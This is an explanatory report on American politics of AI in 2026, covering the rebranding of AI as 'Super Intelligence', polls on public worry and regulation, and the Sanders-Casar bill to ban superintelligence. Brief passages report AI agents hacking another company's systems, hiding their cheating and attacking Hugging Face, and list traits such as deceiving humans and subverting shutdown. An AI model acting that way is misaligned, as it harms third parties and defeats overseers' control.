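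The executive branch has adopted the new term broadly but unevenly. On 2 October AI.gov, the administration's AI policy website, used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October it had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI", according to Inside the Suits. The White House was still using the old term on 8 October, when Trump called people who kept it "THE ENEMY" (Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House*, 2026). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA leaders pressed staff to make the change faster and that some employees raised concerns.

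Giella found both terms still in use in early December. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then writes "AI" four times on the same page. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization". This looks more like untidiness than defiance, since researchers had probably named their projects before the order.

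Trump also told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was "all in to SI, as I call it". The words "as I call it" suggest that the term was Trump's own, and his interviewer continued to say "AI".

Giella reports that on 4 December Trump defended the name again, then conceded that it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. He may have been joking about the word, but he may also have meant AI itself, since he had said in the *60 Minutes* interview that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind.

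### What the new name does to polls and news searches

Pollsters who ask about superintelligence now have to work out what people think the word means. Before September 2026, people who knew the word had probably heard it used for a hypothetical mind. If a 2027 poll asks whether the government should ban superintelligence, some people may take the word to mean ChatGPT and oppose the ban for that reason alone. The poll would then understate support for banning such a mind. The word may also now remind people of Trump, which could make Republicans friendlier to it and Democrats less so. Both effects are guesses so far, and they may be small, since few Americans preferred the new name when YouGov asked.

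Pollsters can reduce the new name's effect on answers by describing the technology in the question, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025. They could also measure that effect by giving half the sample the word and the other half only a description. If the two halves answered alike, the new name would not matter much. Without such a test, a difference between polls taken before and after the order could reflect the new name, a change in opinion, or both.

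News searches have a worse problem because they match a word regardless of its meaning. Giella's headline uses "superintelligence", as one word, for the federal label. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are. A search would count the article once although it covers two different subjects. The day after the order, Michael Dell headed an announcement of computer equipment "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". A rise in the number of articles after 22 September is therefore poor evidence that journalists are paying more attention to the hypothetical machine. A researcher would have to read a sample of the articles and sort them by meaning.

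Searches of federal documents for "AI" can now undercount the government's attention to the subject. Mentions of "AI" on the administration's AI website fell from 45 to none in four weeks, which could be mistaken for a loss of interest. The White House's fact sheet on the order also applies the new name to earlier policies. It refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the government adopted the name, and to the Biden administration's "SI policies". But it keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan", so a search for either term alone will miss some references.

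## How worried are Americans about superintelligence?

Most Americans are at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human survival. In a Quinnipiac University poll of adults nationwide, released on 30 September 2026, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The question does not use the word "superintelligence", Trump's new name for AI, so the new name is very unlikely to have affected the answers.

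But "could potentially" covers even small risks, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be very concerned about it. Far fewer people call extinction likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The two polls differ in date and sample, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. Many of the 73% therefore seem to worry about extinction without expecting it.

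Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News had found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The results are compatible because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only one danger, even if they feared both. The share who fear autonomous agents at all could therefore be well above 33%.

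Many Americans also think that very capable AI is coming. The Future of Life Institute concluded from its 2025 survey that people saw advanced AI as inevitable. YouGov, a polling firm, asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). Few other pollsters have repeated a question about anything like superintelligence, but this one measures belief, not fear. Because it asks whether this will "ever" happen, it also doesn't distinguish people who expect such robots in 2030 from those who expect them in 2300.

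### How has concern changed since 2021?

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It last did so from 22 to 28 June 2026, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of 1.8 points. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

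| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months in which the public could use ChatGPT. According to a note in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew worded the 2021 question differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. That can't account for the jump, because Pew had dropped the old wording by December 2022. Since 2023 the total has barely moved. These answers are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, since a person can dislike AI in daily life without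 having thought about machines that surpass people.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac also found a rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

The alarming events of July to September 2026 seem to have changed these general attitudes very little. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September, about the same as in March. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) said that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said the same in October to the Associated Press and the research organisation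 NORC. The answer options differed slightly, but a large shift would probably still have shown up. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a small rise in the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative, from 36% in August to 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. None of these questions mentions human survival, so fear of extinction could have grown without changing the answers much.

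Some apparent jumps may come from which answers pollsters offer. A month after the Reuters/Ipsos poll, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority in another Ipsos poll thought AI was bad for society. In September, half the sample had called AI's impact neither positive nor negative. People with mixed feelings tend to choose a middle answer when there is one, and Gallup found that 52% thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

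### Who worries most?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to see some danger in AI. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats called AI at least somewhat risky for society. But Democrats are much more likely to be strongly worried. In a Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults, conducted by telephone from 19 to 23 March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Six months later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought its risks were "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

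This reversal is recent. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, and the two drew level only in June 2025, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew text reproduced in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Democrats may have become warier, and some Republicans less worried, because a Republican president was promoting AI. The polls are consistent with this explanation, but they don't test it.

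Women worry more than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned.

In 2021, under-30s were the age group least concerned about AI, but by 2026 a larger share of them were concerned than of people aged 50 to 64. Gallup found an even steeper rise in the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young people were also more likely to say they were familiar with AI, with 64% of Quinnipiac's Generation Z respondents (born from 1997 to 2008) saying they knew a good amount or a great deal about it, compared with 29% of baby boomers.

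It is less clear what worries young people. In the same poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But Pew found under-30s no more likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, and a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely to expect them. McClain and Park add that young adults largely think AI will make creativity and human connection harder to find. There is little sign that young people are especially afraid of superintelligence. On Quinnipiac's general question in March, 35% of Generation Z were very concerned, a slightly smaller share than among baby boomers.

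People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

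Familiarity with AI doesn't remove worry about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The people who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited. Perhaps people who follow AI closely are more impressed by it, and so expect larger effects, both good and bad.

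### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public. Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 experts between August and October. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report that 51% of the public but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap was narrower on the question closest to superintelligence. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI likely to cause major harm to humans over that period, while 46% of experts thought this unlikely. About half the experts doubted that AI would be able to think on its own within the 20 years, while 40% of the public expected it to.

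Pew drew its experts from people who had written or presented for 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so not all the experts build AI systems. The experts who answered may not be typical of the field. Among them, 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to affect the country positively, a wider gap than among the public.

Experts may be calmer because they understand the technology better, or because they chose to work on it. An interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, suggested to Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, that people who thought AI harmful might not enter the field. Yam agreed that they might not stay in it. Pew's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

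"Major harm" could also mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a more precise question in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. So unlike 27% of voters in 2026, the typical researcher would not have called extinction likely, but 5% is still a very high chance of something so bad. Both expert surveys predate the incidents of 2026. If Hinton is right that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, experts may have grown more worried too.

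### Is superintelligence the main worry?

Human survival comes top if one simply lines up the percentages from different polls:

| Worry | Share | What people said | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 73% | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Jobs in general | 71% | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park, June 2026 |
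| Privacy and data security | 69% | AI's effect will be negative over 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Children's safety online | 61% | The same | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Household utility costs | 38% | The same | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
| Own job | 30% of workers | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make it obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |

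This ranking is misleading because it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something could happen than to predict that it will. Annenberg warns against ranking items across even its own two surveys. None of these polls has a question specifically about fraud. The closest is Annenberg's privacy question, but fraud is only one way of misusing personal data.

Open-ended questions are a better way to learn what people fear. In 2025 Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, 57% of the sample, to explain why. Of this group, 17% mentioned loss of control over AI, compared with 27% who mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% inaccurate information, 11% misuse and 9% job loss. A notable number brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The loss-of-control category is broad. The example Yam gave in an interview about the results was someone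 who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is not quite a fear of runaway machines.

Loss of control also outranked misuse in these answers, but misuse came far ahead in Quinnipiac's forced-choice question. One reason may be that Pew counted inaccurate information separately from misuse, even though some of it comes from people using AI to deceive others. People may also rarely think of misuse until a pollster mentions it. In both polls, fear of AI acting on its own was common but was not the main worry.

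People care more about jobs and electricity when these affect them personally. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Worries about electricity are mostly about data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, and 72% of these opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, which comes to about 47% of all adults. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. It interviewed mostly the same people both times, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country had not changed significantly.

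Americans are still hopeful about some uses of AI. In Annenberg's earlier survey, 57% expected it to help medical research, and only 16% expected it to do harm there. But Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and online disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries covered by Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026).

### Why do so few people treat AI as a priority?

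Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. AI's salience was very low in Jain's poll, where only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but didn't name it among their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

People can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about it much or planning to act on it. This may explain why they give both answers, even though nothing could matter more than everyone dying. Few people associate AI with such dangers. When Pew asked in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face five months later.

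Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Quinnipiac's job figures fit this argument, since 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities but only 30% of workers worried about their own jobs. The wording of the question also matters, because voters could name only two issues and someone who feared losing work to AI might have answered "the economy".

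Voters may also see little point in making AI a priority if they trust both parties equally little on it, since even those terrified of superintelligence would then have to choose between the parties on other grounds. Both Ipsos and the October AP-NORC poll found that neither party had a clear advantage on the issue.

Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm is real, and compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The poll came before the Hugging Face attack, so AI may have become more salient since. But the attack did not harm most voters in a way they would notice, as a higher electricity bill would.

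## Do Americans want superintelligence banned, slowed or regulated?

Most Americans want the government to regulate powerful AI, and most think AI is developing too fast. Whether most also want a ban depends largely on what alternatives the pollster offers. In June 2026, 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation at all. When the same voters could choose mandatory safety standards instead, only 21% chose the ban. The AI Policy Institute reports both results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and gives the full wording of the questions in *AI Toplines* (2026).

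The table compares these results with five other polls. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found the most support for a bill that includes a ban (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked voters about companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the pace of AI in general. The other two are Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey.

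| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | What people could choose or support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | Released 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | The planned Sanders-Casar bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban "for the time being" on AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", or "no regulation" | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
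| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Same voters | The same ban, or "regulatory guardrails" that companies must adopt | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Same voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% another option or no answer |
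| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI, from never to "as quickly as possible" | 30% never, 34% not until proof of safety and control, 5% as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
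| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### How the alternatives change the answer

A forced choice measures only which of the stated options people prefer. A voter who wants safety tests for new models but doesn't want to stop anyone building them couldn't say so in answer to the AI Policy Institute's first question, and might choose the ban because it seems closer to testing than no regulation does. When the institute offered guardrails as an option, two-thirds of voters chose them. The institute describes the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

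The same thing happened when the institute asked about local data centres. 57% of voters wanted to keep new ones out of their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements.

Quinnipiac offered a middle option from the start, and "slow down" was the most popular answer, at 47%. Another 30% chose "stop." It is therefore accurate to report either that 77% of Americans want AI slowed or stopped or that most don't want it stopped. CBS News reached the second conclusion from its own poll in the same month.

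Fox News has asked about the pace of AI both with and without a middle option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that, given only two options in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 wanted to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The following month, Fox asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 said too quickly and 3 in 10 said the right pace. The questions differ in other ways too, but some who chose "careful" in December were probably content with the current speed.

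The AI Policy Institute's 21% measures support for a ban on any AI more powerful than today's, even a slightly better chatbot, rather than on superintelligence alone. Most people would call this ban a pause, since it would end once research had proved the new systems safe. Someone could reject it and still want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The guardrails option requires companies to prevent AI from "evading human control", so some voters may have thought it would rule out a dangerous superintelligence anyway. None of the questions in the table offers a choice between strict safety standards and a ban on superintelligence alone.

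### Agreeing with a statement

People tend to agree with statements a pollster puts to them, especially if they have not thought much about the subject. In an experiment described by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in 1981, about 60% of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another agreed with the opposite statement.

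This may be one reason why 82% of the AI Policy Institute's voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The statement mentions no downside or alternative. Since 66% of the same voters preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. Those answers are compatible, since these voters could have seen guardrails as the way to make companies demonstrate control. But the 82% should not all be counted as supporters of a ban.

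The Future of Life Institute also asked people to rate several approaches separately. Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI had 73% support, and an immediate pause until there was proof of safety had 64%. At least 37% therefore supported both, although a government could not do both at once. The figures show how many people find each approach acceptable, but not which one they prefer.

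The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, cites an Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advances. These views are compatible, but a campaigner for regulation could quote only the first figure and an AI company only the second.

However, Americans do not automatically agree when asked about regulating AI. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% agreed in a late 2025 survey that the government should strictly regulate AI. That is much lower than 82%, perhaps because "strictly" put off people who wanted milder rules.

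Even the choice of verb can affect poll answers. In an experiment published in 1941, 54% of Americans who had an opinion said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% in a comparable group said it should not allow them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The AI Policy Institute's ban would make new systems "illegal", while the Future of Life Institute asked whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI. Some people who say nobody should build such AI may be reluctant to make building it a crime.

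### Definitions and arguments

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey read a detailed description of superhuman AI before they answered. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the survey, reproduces the description. It refers to systems that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design even better AI, and says that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also says that supporters expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks".

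A description like this keeps people from answering about chatbots, but it can also influence their answers. Many people would find the point about months or weeks alarming, and the description doesn't mention researchers who expect slower progress. But the survey also asked about benefits, and 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, almost the same as the 66% who called possible extinction a good reason not to.

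AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, and the Future of Life Institute found that 64% want superhuman AI held back. The two results have little to do with each other, because AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI technology in general.

Bryson Gillette found 64% opposition in 2025 and 58% in 2026, but these figures don't show that opposition fell, because the firm changed both the question and the group it polled. In 2026 it asked registered voters, instead of all adults, about companies building superintelligent AI. A voter might oppose companies building it but accept a government project, or might disapprove of the companies without wanting a law against them. In the 2026 poll, 61% thought people would keep little or no control over such a system.

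The 2025 survey also tested what people knew about current AI. Among those who scored high, 72% thought that superhuman AI should be developed only once proven safe, or never, compared with 49% of those who scored low. High scorers were also more likely to have been to college, so education or something related to it may explain part of the difference. About half of the respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, however, supported unrestricted development of advanced AI.

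Some pollsters mention the possible downsides of regulation in their questions. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a bill that would require companies to test the most powerful systems before release. It told them that supporters thought this would prevent large-scale harm, while opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The bill was supported by 71% and opposed by 13%. Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour.

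The question about the testing bill presents regulation "with the counterargument attached", as the institute's report says its central questions do, but the question offering a choice between guardrails and a ban does not. Its guardrails option lists the disasters guardrails are supposed to prevent, without mentioning their possible drawbacks or whether they would work. Elsewhere in the poll, voters preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. That is better evidence that they want binding rules because neither option listed disasters, although this question also left out the drawbacks.

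A University of Maryland survey gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60 and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, and 74 to 81% found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty. This suggests that people can support a ban even when they find objections to it convincing, though the result might be different for superintelligence.

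A randomized experiment could measure these effects directly. A pollster could give half of a sample the choice between a ban on superintelligence and no rules, and give the other half safety standards as a third option. Other random groups could read the arguments for and against a ban before answering. The AI Policy Institute's comparison comes close, but all its voters got all three pairs of options, so some may have rejected the ban partly because an earlier question had mentioned guardrails.

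### Sponsors with a stake

Three of the six polls come from organisations with a political interest in the subject. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, the AI Policy Institute works for government oversight of its risks, and Data for Progress supports progressive policies. Even when the answers are genuine, a sponsor can get a result that helps its cause by choosing the question and which number to put in the headline.

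For example, the poll that found 68% support for the Sanders-Casar bill asked voters about a description of the plan, before the bill was published. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the plan on 3 September, and Data for Progress released its poll six days later. Sanders and Casar did not publish the bill until 23 September, as Cappelletti reported. The plan also combined a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI, so someone who liked only the pause might still have supported the whole package.

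The AI Policy Institute itself seems to prefer the middle option. It reports a "safety majority" that prefers standards to both a ban and no regulation. It also claims that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but the only other option in that question was a data centre without guardrails. The institute's full published results show that Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, when voters could keep data centres out altogether.

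People still cite an older result from the same institute, published in September 2023, that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. It is too old to show what people think after the events of 2026. It is also easy to confuse with the 63% who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation in June 2026, but they were asked a different question.

Pollsters without an obvious stake also find strong support for regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July 2026, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. The influence of sponsors therefore can't explain the general demand for rules, though it has more effect on whether that demand looks like support for a ban.

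### How much of the difference could be chance?

A pollster who questions 1,007 people chosen completely at random can calculate the margin of error like this:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1007) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split (0.5 × 0.5), the case with the largest margin of error. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 95% of random samples.

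The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 voters, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±3.09. The poll's margin is wider because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method raise a poll's variance. Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others', for example because too few people without degrees took part. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. The poll is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people.

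Other pollsters' figures imply similar design effects. Annenberg reports 1.67 for its survey, and AP-NORC's margin of ±2.9 for 2,140 people implies about 1.87. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of ±4.7, which implies about 2.3. But the margin of ±2.2 for the institute's 2025 survey is what the formula gives for 2,000 people without allowing for weighting, although Bryson Gillette weighted the results. A design effect of 1.85 would raise it to about ±3.0.

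Most of the important gaps are too big to be chance. Support for the ban the AI Policy Institute asked about fell 42 points when the alternative changed, ten times the reported margin of error. The institute's 45-point gap between guardrails and a ban has a margin of error of only about 7 points. Quinnipiac's 17-point gap between "slow down" and "stop" would exceed sampling error even in a poll of 500 people.

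The gaps between similar-looking polls are less certain. If every poll had a design effect of 1.85, the difference between Data for Progress's 68% and the Future of Life Institute's 64% would be within sampling error. The 10-point gap between Data for Progress and Bryson Gillette's 58% would exceed it, and the 6-point gap between Bryson Gillette's two results would only just exceed it. But these polls asked different questions of different groups, so even a real difference between them would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

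The margin of error also leaves out some of the most serious problems. The AI Policy Institute recruited voters through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by age, race, gender, education and past vote can't correct. Some people click through online surveys without reading them, although the institute gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. Interviewing more people wouldn't fix a misleading question either, because they could all misunderstand it in the same way.

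### What people want under every wording

Very few Americans want AI to develop faster. The share who say it is moving too slowly was 6% in the Fox poll of January 2026, 2% in a March survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 1% in a poll by YouGov (2026) that ended on 1 June, and 8% in AP-NORC's September poll. The share who say it is moving too fast varies much more. It was 57% in the Blue Rose survey, where 15% were not sure, and 71% in an earlier YouGov poll in May. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast. These differences make it hard to identify a trend.

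Few people want to leave safety to the companies either. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, 24% preferred company-led standards to government-led ones, 22% preferred voluntary safety reviews to required ones, and 8% preferred no regulation to guardrails. Even when the only alternative was a ban, no more than 17% chose no regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

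Majorities of both parties want rules, although Democrats are more worried about the speed of development. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between guardrails and a ban, 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans chose guardrails. Only half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required reviews of advanced models to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters.

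Support for a permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to measure. The clearest figure comes from a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, taken before the incidents of 2026, in which 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The institute reaches a majority only by adding the 34% who would allow development after proof of safety and control. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because waiting for proof would amount to a permanent ban if nobody ever finds a way to prove that a superintelligence is safe.

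## What do Democrats and progressives propose to do about it?

Democrats have no common policy on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar want to ban it, while other members of Congress and several Democratic governors prefer standards, inspections or independent oversight. The Sanders-Casar bill goes the furthest, partly because it would forbid much more than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

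### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second is AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

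The ban would start at AGI because of the word "match". It is also unclear which humans the sponsors mean. A system that equals an average adult at most office tasks may exist years before one that equals the best specialists.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. That article, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Common Dreams between them mention six abilities, which are probably the ones on the list:

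- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- subverting commands to shut it down

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even for internal use. Covering internal use matters because a company could use an unreleased model to design its successor, and a law limited to public products would not cover that.

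The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would have no fixed length, so an administration that disliked AI could prolong it by writing the rules slowly. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The United States regulates new medicines in roughly this way, but drug regulators have established methods for judging whether a medicine is safe, and there is no agreed test for whether people can control a very capable AI.

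Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on them.

### Would it ban today's AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies are developing now. It cites the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's list of forbidden traits includes both abilities.

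The wording mostly supports this objection. In July, OpenAI's agents showed they could hack into another company's computers. Axios reported that they also tried to hide their cheating while telling one another they were breaking the rules, which looks like an attempt to deceive humans. In 2025, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on one of its models because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

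The research trait is harder to judge. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks there is no such doubt about "automate". That word is open to dispute too, because a court could take automating "the process" of research to mean all of it, and people still direct the work at the leading companies. The models would still be illegal, however, because any one of the other traits is enough.

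The ban on possession could also affect people outside the AI companies. A university that had downloaded a capable model to study its hacking skills might have to delete it.

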